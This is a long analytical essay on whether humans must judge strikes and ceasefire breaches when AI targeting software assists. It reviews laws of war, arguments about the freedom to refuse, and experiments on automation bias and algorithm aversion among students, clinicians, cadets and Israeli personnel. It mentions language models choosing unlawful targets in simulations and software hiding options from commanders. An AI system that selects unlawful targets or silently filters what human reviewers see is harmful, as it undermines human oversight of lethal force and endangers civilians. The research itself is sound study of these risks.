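Whether the crew fired deliberately and whether the opposing army is responsible are closer to questions of fact. The crew may have aimed badly in training, acted out of private anger, or belonged to a group that the opposing army does not control. The 94 per cent may measure only how precisely the radar located the launch point, which would not help much with either question. An intercepted order would help a great deal, and software might be the first to find one. But someone still has to judge when an army has left so many offenders unpunished that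 the other side may infer its consent.

The premise about who bears the duty also looks different here. Article 40 gives the right to denounce an armistice to the parties, whereas the duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. Governments also act through people, but those who decide whether to end a ceasefire may be ministers with a day to think. It should be easier to secure careful human judgement from them than from an officer who has only a minute to decide. The officer's own decision about the orchard is usually narrower, because her orders will have settled much of it in advance.

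### Testing the premises

Some rules need very little evaluation in context once they are written down. A ceasefire line is a set of coordinates, and software can check every proposed strike against it without errors from fatigue. It can do the same with a no-strike list, which records hospitals, schools and other places that a force must not attack without special clearance.

Encoded rules of this kind work well for blocking strikes but badly for permitting them. If the officer's orders forbid all fire into a zone, the software can block a strike there without anyone having to make a judgement. But a building is not a lawful target just because it isn't on the list, since a clinic may have opened there last week. Somebody also has to keep the list and the map current, and a ceasefire can change both overnight.

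*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues more broadly that AI will make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. This is plausible for some of them. When a drone can supply a second camera angle in ten seconds, there is less room to dispute whether a second look was feasible. A good count of the people in a building also makes the estimate of expected harm more exact, but the commander still has to decide whether that harm is excessive.

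Some targets also hardly need evaluation. The ICRC observes that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. A missile over open sea does not change its legal status, and nobody lives near it. The two people walking towards a row of houses require far more evaluation. So the premise is true of the rules in general, but its practical importance varies greatly with the target.

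Almost nobody disputes that the law is addressed to people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how large language models behave in simulated military decisions, quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". Because a model cannot break the law, the study treats its choice of an unlawful target as a risk that arises if a human approves it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The draft rules on autonomous weapons that the ICRC (2026) commented on in August also require human judgement and control.

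The premise supports human accountability, but it does not show that a person must judge at the moment of the strike. A taxpayer who must file a correct return may use software she has good reason to trust. She answers for the result but need not redo the sums. A commander might likewise answer for every strike without personally evaluating each one. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) report the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen's argument that the law of war does not require direct human control over weapons. Even the ICRC accepts that commanders may make their assessment before they activate an autonomous weapon, provided that strict limits on its targets, area and running time let them assess every strike it might make.

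The officer's 87 per cent figure is not itself the evaluation, since at most it identifies the object the man is carrying. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl warns that users may overlook how much a system's probabilistic logic differs from reasoning about what one ought to do. She gives the example of software that analyses how people walk to detect threats, which may flag a disabled civilian whose gait is unlike anything in the training data. An operator with the same assumptions about normal movement is unlikely to notice the mistake.

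It is harder to show that no software could ever do the evaluation. A large language model can already write a page that weighs expected harm against military advantage and gives reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky think it possible that machines will distinguish fighters from civilians, and even assess proportionality, more accurately than people do. For distinction we know roughly what that would mean. The object was a launcher or a pipe, so an army can run a trial and count the mistakes on each side. If the software makes fewer, in conditions like those at the line, it is difficult to insist that the officer's eye must prevail. (Human Rights Watch replies that armies are fielding these systems faster than anyone can test them properly, which is a good reason for caution now but not an objection in principle.)

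Proportionality has no such answer key. An army could compare the software's assessments with those of a panel of experienced commanders, but a close match would show only that the software imitates the panel. If the commanders disagreed, the army would have no agreed standard for calling the software more accurate than any of them. The premise is therefore strongest when the legal question is whether harm is excessive or a breach is serious, and weakest when the task is to recognize an object.

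Soldiers get frightened, tired and angry, and this can affect their judgement. An officer who lost two soldiers on the road last month may see a launcher because she expects one. This source of error does not affect software. Greipl observes that the law's imagined decision-maker is perfectly rational, free of emotion and in control of the technology, which no actual officer is. Shany and Shereshevsky add that the law of war is a pragmatic body of rules whose main purpose is to reduce suffering. On that view, it would be odd for the law to require human review if software reduced suffering more.

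This is a serious reply, but it depends on a comparison between officers and software that nobody can make in general terms. Software reflects its builders' choices and blind spots, and it can repeat one error at every post along the line, while a tired officer's mistake is usually hers alone. The reply also assumes that an army must choose between officers' judgement and software. Greipl mentions research on using AI to help people manage their emotions while deciding, and an army could use software to challenge an angry officer's identification before she fires.

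### The ability to refuse

Some scholars defend human judgement on grounds other than accuracy. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes". Shany and Shereshevsky find this incomplete, because people also decide to programme and deploy autonomous weapons, and it is not obvious why a soldier's decision to make a lawful attack should be morally different from those decisions. They begin their own argument by granting that the machine might follow the law better than the soldier.

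The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always decline. Shany and Shereshevsky use an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but didn't, partly because the man was holding up his trousers.

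Other writers explain the value of such moments by compassion, and then have to answer the objection that soldiers also feel hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, which would matter even if Orwell had held his fire on a whim. As long as a person can decline to shoot, nobody on the battlefield has to see the outcome as fixed. Shany and Shereshevsky connect this with human dignity, which they think includes the sense that people shape their own lives. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds removes the possibility that someone will decline to shoot.

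They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the argument, so it makes autonomous weapons harder to justify without ruling them out. They also accept that engineers might one day build a machine that sometimes holds fire as people do, which would weaken the argument, but they see few signs that any state plans to. They do not claim that existing law clearly bans autonomous weapons. They find some support for their position in the law of war's general principle of humanity and more in human rights law, but they are unsure whether states will accept either basis.

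Shany and Shereshevsky do not think the argument carries over directly to decision-support systems, because an officer who uses one is still formally able to choose. If she defers to the software, she presumably does so because she thinks it is better at identifying lawful targets, and she can still decide to spare a lawful target. She may feel pressure to approve, but soldiers have always acted under pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible.

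This sets a very low standard for oversight. An officer who approves every red box after four seconds still meets it, because the officer has the formal ability to refuse. The argument gives an army a reason to keep that ability, but no reason to make sure that anyone thinks before approving. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this limit and treat the accuracy of the software, and people's capacity to check it, as separate concerns.

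A ceasefire complicates the argument further, though this too is an inference from writing about open war. In Orwell's case the soldier was expected to shoot, so doing otherwise spared a life. Under a ceasefire soldiers are expected to hold fire, and one who does otherwise may kill someone and restart the war. The freedom to refuse is still valuable, particularly when a government decides whether to denounce an armistice after a serious breach. The government has a right to denounce it but no duty to, so it can let the breach pass. A system that recommended denunciation whenever the legal conditions were met would fail to account for that choice.

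### Restraint when lawful targets multiply

The law does not require armies to attack every lawful target, and they have usually left many alone, for moral, pragmatic or operational reasons or because they could not attack them all. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarizes an argument he developed with Shany that decision-support systems threaten this restraint. He imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army that attacked even a modest fraction of these could cause far more destruction than before without breaking any rule.

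These figures are illustrative, and Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical. An army with 50 new targets a day still needs aircraft and munitions to attack them, and its commanders may have other reasons to hold back. He also leaves open whether a state without such systems would destroy much less in a bitter urban war, or would attack as widely as its human analysts allowed.

If he is right, however, reviewing each strike carefully would not solve the problem. Fifty officers could each examine one target thoroughly and correctly find it lawful, and the total would be just as large. Someone would have to judge the campaign as a whole. Shany and Shereshevsky consider, among other remedies, tightening proportionality for strikes assisted by these systems, either by presuming a strike illegal when expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold or by allowing such strikes only against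 high-value targets. The threshold would be the sort of number that worries Dorsey. It might do less damage as a limit than as permission, but commanders could easily come to treat any expected harm below it as acceptable. Shereshevsky points out that the defending side might respond to tighter rules by placing more fighters among civilians.

A ceasefire ought to reduce the problem, because it withdraws permission to attack most of the targets on the list. How much it does so depends on the wording. Where a party may strike only at attacks that are under way or imminent, finding a hundred more rocket stores gives it no new right to fire. Under a clause like the one in the April 2026 agreement on Lebanon, which covers "planned" attacks, each store could become an arguable target. Breaches can multiply in the same way. If patrols used to notice 40 violations a year and a network of sensors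 now logs 4,000, a government that wants a reason to resume fighting will find one more easily. (The numbers are invented, and so far as Shany and Shereshevsky's argument goes, the application to ceasefires is an inference.)

### Three claims about judgement

When an official promises that a human will make the final decision, listeners may hear three claims: that applying the rules takes judgement, that a human must supply it, and that the human reviewer does supply it. The rules largely determine whether judgement is needed. Whether it must come from a human is a legal and moral question, although evidence about how people and software perform is relevant. Whether reviewers actually exercise judgement is mainly an empirical question.

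An officer can approve every strike without anyone weighing the harm. If a lawyer shows convincingly that the officer has to weigh it herself, an army may answer that she approves every strike, but her approval alone does not make the procedure lawful. The lawyer's argument is then a reason to change the procedure.

Critics of the technology go too far when they treat it as established that human reviewers defer to it. Human Rights Watch states without qualification that automation bias leads users to defer to machine outputs. The ICRC is more careful, saying that users "may" show the bias, though it adds that stress makes it more pronounced. Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical writers often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, and an experiment he ran with two colleagues found no sign of the bias. Even if later studies support him,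 they will not show that it makes no legal difference who judges, and strong evidence of automation bias would not show that software should decide instead.

Measurement cannot settle everything about the reviewer either. Suppose trials show that the officer catches four out of five of the software's false alarms. That is good evidence that she is exercising some judgement of her own. But the one she misses could be a farmer carrying a pipe, and the people who write her orders have to decide whether four out of five is enough.

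## Laboratory research on why people over-rely on automated advice

Research on over-reliance began in aviation. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring in airliners, psychologists working with NASA studied what people do when an automated message is wrong or missing. They called over-reliance on automation "automation bias." In their experiments, a computer displayed messages, some of them deliberately wrong, which did not require machine learning.

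### The simulated-flight experiment of 1999

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone. There were 100 of these events over the eight flights.

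Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said that the map and gauges were always accurate. At six of the 100 events the aid gave no message, and at another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students could avoid all twelve errors by checking the map and gauges on the same screen.

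On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The result for missed events is stronger evidence than the result for wrong instructions, because both groups faced the same events but the unaided students had no instructions to follow.

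Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 against 84 for the others, because the aid helped them at the 88 events where it worked properly. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid is worth having. At a ceasefire line, some mistakes are far more serious than others, so a higher total score could come with a worse outcome.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Officers' descriptions of how they treat alerts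 may therefore differ from how they respond to them in practice.

### Three reviews of the early research

A 2012 review of 74 papers by Kate Goddard and two colleagues found automation bias to be "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). Researchers had found the effect in many kinds of work, but this conclusion doesn't show how large it is in any of them. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) describes a fragmented literature in which researchers reported the bias in very different ways. Few of the studies reported whether the difference from a control group was statistically significant.

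The 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey focused on the causes of automation bias and complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. It treated the two as overlapping results of too much trust in automation. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) summarize it in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, one condition the review associated with more bias is an aid that recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. So an officer at a ceasefire line may be more likely to make a mistake when a screen recommends a drone strike than when it reports two people and a long object.

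### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka's group thought that people use automated advice as a shortcut, following messages to avoid the effort of checking the gauges and assuming that nothing has happened if no message appears. The shortcut usually works. The aid's instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, so a student who checked every one would usually have learned nothing new.

The students did not follow the aid because they overestimated it. When the researchers asked them afterwards how often its instructions were right, their average answer was about 82 per cent. They thought it less reliable than it was and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Beliefs did matter to some extent, since students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. The students who felt that it had taken responsibility off them made more. (These are correlations among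 39 people, and they do not show which came first.)

Sharing responsibility might also explain why a second person does not necessarily help. People tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka suspected that they treat a computer as another member of the group. In a further experiment, she gave 144 students the fallible aid and compared those flying alone with crews of two. The co-pilot had to help watch the display while doing multiplication problems. The crews and the lone pilots did not differ significantly in how many events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed.

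Divided attention may partly explain automation bias in the flight students, who were busy with the joystick, and an officer watching one screen while answering a radio is in a similar position. Lyell and Coiera also found the bias in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, and they attribute it more to the total mental effort a decision takes than to the number of things a person is doing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 medical students who prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Correct alerts sharply reduced the students' errors and wrong ones increased them, but neither interruptions nor more complex cases made the bias worse.

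Lyell and Coiera put more weight on how hard it is to check the advice. The harder it is, the more likely people are to trust the system without checking. A doctor can confirm a patient's recorded allergy in seconds, but may need an hour of reading to confirm that two rare drugs interact. The same would apply to an officer who has to telephone two other units to find out whether a patrol is friendly. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the flight students could check the advice just by moving their eyes.

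The effects of workload and time pressure are harder to assess because experiments have produced conflicting results. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that varied how long people could look at a problem before seeing the AI's answer, and how long they had to decide afterwards. With less time to decide, people moved closer to the AI's answer. With more time to look beforehand, they relied more on their own judgement. On spatial-reasoning problems, they resisted the AI's suggestions even when rushed. The officer sees the software's label as soon as she looks at the screen, so she has no time to consider the problem without it.

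In a 2025 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Time pressure did not make them adopt wrong estimates more often, but when they did adopt one, their answers got much worse.

### Looking at the evidence and deferring anyway

The pathologists had already examined the samples and formed a view, so laziness about checking cannot explain their mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish deferring to software in this way from failing to look at all. Someone who approves a strike without opening the video is negligent, whereas someone who watches it, thinks she sees a pipe, and approves because the software's score is 87 per cent has looked properly but trusted the software's judgement over her own.

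Deferring to automated advice is sometimes sensible. In 67 of 560 estimates, the pathologists gave up their own answer for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had been right (about 7 per cent of all estimates). Deferring therefore did slightly more harm than good, but the difference is small enough to be chance. An expert who was unsure of her own estimate could reasonably have followed the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that her confidence is irrelevant, because trust is well placed only if it matches what the system can do. Their argument is convincing when she knows of a weakness that affects the case in front of her. An officer who has heard that the software confuses pipes with launchers has much less excuse for deferring to it about a pipe.

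Labelling advice as coming from an AI can be enough to change behaviour. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people played a game for money in which they decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose earlier choices they could see. Among those who thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice to cooperate was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert.

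### Experiments with current AI

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Eleven of the studies were in healthcare and five in national security. The review included only work that addressed over-reliance, so it is a better guide to the causes of over-reliance than to how common the problem is.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found one of the largest effects when they asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among inexperienced radiologists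 and from 82 per cent to about 46 among the very experienced.

The review warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because the product was fictional and the researchers set its error rate. The comparison between groups is still useful, since all of them saw suggestions from the same source. Experience clearly helped people avoid acting on a wrong suggestion that a case was serious. But according to Romeo and Conti, omission errors were about as common among veterans as among beginners. An earlier study of pilots, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Romeo and Conti also report a study by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than to reject a false alarm.

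Other experiments have found no automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants judged teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and the civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow the algorithm. Romeo and Conti add that people followed the advice selectively, giving more weight to a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name.

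These results conflict less with the flight experiment than they seem to, because Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a person's. Somebody who follows advice from either source too readily would show the bias in Skitka's design but not in theirs. Their finding about names suggests a separate risk. If the officer already expects men from a certain village to be fighters, she may accept the software's label for them and question it for everyone else.

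Large language models add fluent explanations to their advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomized study in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when such a model gave them wrong advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without good reason in about a third of cases. A commander who asks an officer using such a model how sure she is may therefore learn little about whether she is right.

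### The base rate after the fighting stops

Alerts deserve less reliance once real threats become rare, and a short formula gives the size of the drop. If *d* is the share of real threats that a system detects, *f* is the share of harmless movements that it wrongly flags, and *b* is the base rate of threats, then:

Share of alerts that are right = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line is the number of alerts on real threats, and the bottom line is the total number of alerts. In an invented example, a system at the officer's line examines 1,000 movements, detects 95 per cent of real threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless movements.

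| | Heavy fighting | Ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 300 | 20 |
| Alerts on real threats | 285 | 19 |
| Alerts on harmless movements | 35 | 49 |
| All alerts | 320 | 68 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 89% | 28% |
| Real threats with no alert | 15 | 1 |

With this system, half of all alerts are wrong when threats make up 5 per cent of movements, and most are wrong when threats are rarer. False alarms rise only from 35 to 49, but correct alerts, which used to outnumber them by eight to one, fall sharply.

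A reviewer who approves every correct alert and 10 per cent of the 49 false alarms would act wrongly about 5 times. If she accepted 50 per cent of the false alarms, she would act wrongly about 25 times, and at 90 per cent about 44 times. She would never see the one threat that the system missed, however carefully she reviewed the alerts.

A reviewer who accepts half of the false alarms would have seemed fairly reliable during the fighting. Most alerts were correct then, so only about 6 per cent of her approvals would have been wrong. Under the ceasefire, with the same habits and software, more than half of her approvals are wrong.

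### Trust carried over from the war

An officer's trust in a decision-support system might outlast the conditions that justified it, though this is inferred from civilian experiments rather than observed under a ceasefire.

The officer has good reason to trust the alerts after months in which nearly nine in ten were right. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. They also report that people tend to carry trust from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. If this applies to the officer, she could trust a new ceasefire-monitoring program because she trusted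 the old targeting software.

The ceasefire brings other conditions that seem to make over-reliance worse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong when cases are ambiguous, when the condition is rare, and under time pressure. The situation with the two people approaching the houses meets all three conditions. If the software does worse on scenes unlike its wartime footage, its output may not reveal the problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a usually reliable system can keep making confident predictions about cases unlike its training data, and that a busy clinician may not question them.

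The officer might instead develop algorithm aversion if she finds out that 49 of the 68 alerts were false, because people lose trust in a system when they see it fail, especially the first time. She might then start to dismiss alerts, including some of the 19 that are right. But if she refuses a strike and the two people disappear among the houses, she may never learn what they were carrying. If she approves it, she may learn only when a body is examined. She also gets far fewer alerts to learn from, 68 instead of 320 in every 1,000 movements. If the army never tells officers how their alerts turned out, they have little chance to adjust.

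### Options that never reach the reviewer

All of this assumes that the person can see the evidence against the advice, as the flight students could have by looking at their gauges. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that targeting software creates a separate problem when it determines which options reach a commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which someone gives too much weight to one of several visible options. In what he calls the triage trap, the software filters out the alternatives before anyone weighs them, and the commander can only approve or refuse what is left.

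Suppose the officer's software scores forty movements at dusk and shows her only the highest, the pair with the long object. The fifth-highest is a group of six people laying pipes along a ditch a few hundred metres away. Anyone who saw both groups would guess that the pair belonged to the work party. The officer sees only the pair, marked by a red box, and can't tell what they are doing even after studying the video closely. This is not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because they require contrary evidence that the person could realistically have reached.

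Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side and his team used an AI system to watch a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team. The man left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's footage below footage with higher-confidence matches. After another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the recording and recognized his uneven walk. Finding him in the footage took a second source of information, a stored recording and time to watch it. This is one anecdote from an opinion essay, so it doesn't show how often such misses happen.

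A researcher who gives officers a set of alerts and counts their mistakes will learn how they treat the alerts, but to learn what the software left out, she must also examine the movements it never flagged.

### Students, clinicians and soldiers

The participants in the flight experiment were undergraduates earning course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one. They also had gauges that the researchers guaranteed to be accurate, while the officer has only a grainy video and perhaps a patrol on the radio. Her checks would be harder and less conclusive, which on Lyell and Coiera's account should make over-reliance more likely. But she has trained for this decision and knows that she could kill someone, and both might make her more careful.

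Clinicians are a closer match in some respects, since they are trained professionals whose mistakes can kill. But an enemy may use disguise to defeat the software, which a tumour does not do, and radiologists are not usually in danger from what they are looking for. Danger could increase or decrease reliance. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Sato and colleagues, which involved only laboratory risk. People in the high-risk condition trusted an imperfect alarm system more, regardless of how reliable it was, particularly when they were busy.

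Most of these experiments also leave out the fact that soldiers work under orders, and that a superior may expect an approval or punish a mistaken one. Military training could reduce over-reliance or encourage it, and there is little research on military tasks to determine which. Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, so people can follow bad advice with good evidence in front of them. That figure cannot be used to estimate the share of false alarms an officer would accept, which depends on her training, her orders, and what her screen lets her check in a minute.

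## Experiments on military tasks and with military personnel

Few researchers have tested automation bias on a military task, and fewer have tested it on soldiers. Five studies published since 2023 used a military task, military participants, or both, and their results look contradictory. Civilians followed wrong advice, while West Point cadets mostly resisted it. Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human colleagues, Australian cadets seemed to ignore the software, and senior American officers said their trust would depend on the details. The studies gave participants different decisions to make and measured different things, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

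### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that a junior soldier might do. Participants decided whether an aeroplane in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned at once whether each answer was right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

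In most test rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice, so the first answer was final.

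The main measure was how often people changed their answers, which they did in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much participants knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Holding other characteristics constant, they estimated that people with the lowest combined score changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

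The curve describes reliance on the advice, and not all reliance is automation bias. The advice was right about half the time, and people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one used it well. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could therefore reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. Another result suggests better judgement. Among people who had done poorly during practice, nearly 70 per cent of the switches made by those with the most AI background corrected a mistake, compared with about half for those with the least. However, the top of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

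Participants were also bad at the task, which gave them a simpler reason to take advice. They got an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice pictures right, barely better than chance. Those who got none right went on to change their answers in more than 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Someone who is guessing loses nothing, on average, by deferring to an extensively trained adviser, so it is hard to call all of this deference over-reliance.

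Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect people who do this job in real life to do it differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025. They invited 529 West Point cadets, of whom 236 did the same task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The analysis of automation bias covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent and civilians in 45.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

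Kahn and colleagues describe these as shares of all the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. That total includes trials with correct advice, so the 3.9 per cent is lower than the chance that a cadet who receives wrong advice will follow it. Kahn and colleagues estimated that chance separately, using only the trials with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. With only 236 cadets, the true rate for them could plausibly be between about 4 and 12 per cent.

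The 45 per cent figure for rejected advice needs more caution. The 702 civilians did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, or roughly 1,560 rounds in all. The published total is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer. Contradictory advice from all ten rounds would give a similar total, but Kahn and colleagues say that they left out the harder rounds. If agreement was included, a cadet who gave the right answer, saw the AI confirm it and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. This problem affects the figures for wrong advice much less, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given. Kahn and colleagues also point out that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

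Military training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and people who can see the answer for themselves need advice less. The difference in resistance to wrong advice remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

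The two groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that telling aeroplanes apart takes no knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm could easily have changed in those years. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it.

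The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. Trusting a well-tested adviser more makes sense where testing improves accuracy, but in this experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often. An officer at a ceasefire line could make a similar mistake if she trusts her software because it passed its trials during the war, when far more of its alerts were right.

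The aircraft task also did not test for omission errors, in which a person misses an enemy because the software did not flag it. An officer who has stopped watching the video would fail in this way. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, and the round ended if none came, so a lack of advice could not cause them to miss an enemy.

### Decisions to use force

The largest study of soldiers, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), involved a task closer to a decision to kill than sorting pictures of aeroplanes. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a targeting system that a military uses, and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people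 would defer more to intelligence from an AI than to the same kind of intelligence from human analysts.

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes the result as "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and adds that the explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

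This counts against automation bias only if some of the recommendations were wrong. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a wrong recommendation or how often participants caught one. The reported results therefore measure soldiers' willingness to approve recommendations, not how well they detect errors.

In a hypothetical example, soldiers review 100 recommended strikes, of which 60 are sound and 40 are mistakes. They approve 80 when the recommendations come from human officers and 70 when the same recommendations come from software. Because only 60 strikes are sound, at least 10 of the 70 approved on the software's advice are mistakes. An experiment that compares only the approval totals would show aversion to the software but would not detect those mistaken approvals.

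It is also unclear whether the extra detail helped the soldiers or did harm. It may have made them readier to approve sound strikes, or readier to approve all strikes, including mistaken ones, and the gap would close either way. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. It still deserves weight because it tested many military personnel on a close copy of a real system.

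An Australian study did include wrong advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner covering colleagues on foot with a remote-controlled weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint. In a video lasting about 20 seconds, a person walked into view, and the trainee either shot him with a mouse click or held fire. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so carrying one did not make a person a target. The trainees' orders were to fire only after a "positive identification of hostile intent", which is very close to the orders of the officer at the line.

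In one set of clips the person produced a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Each scene came in three versions, one with a correct label on the screen, one with a wrong label and one with no label. The labels looked like those from software that recognizes objects in video. The first 54 trainees saw clear pictures, and the labels made no difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees.

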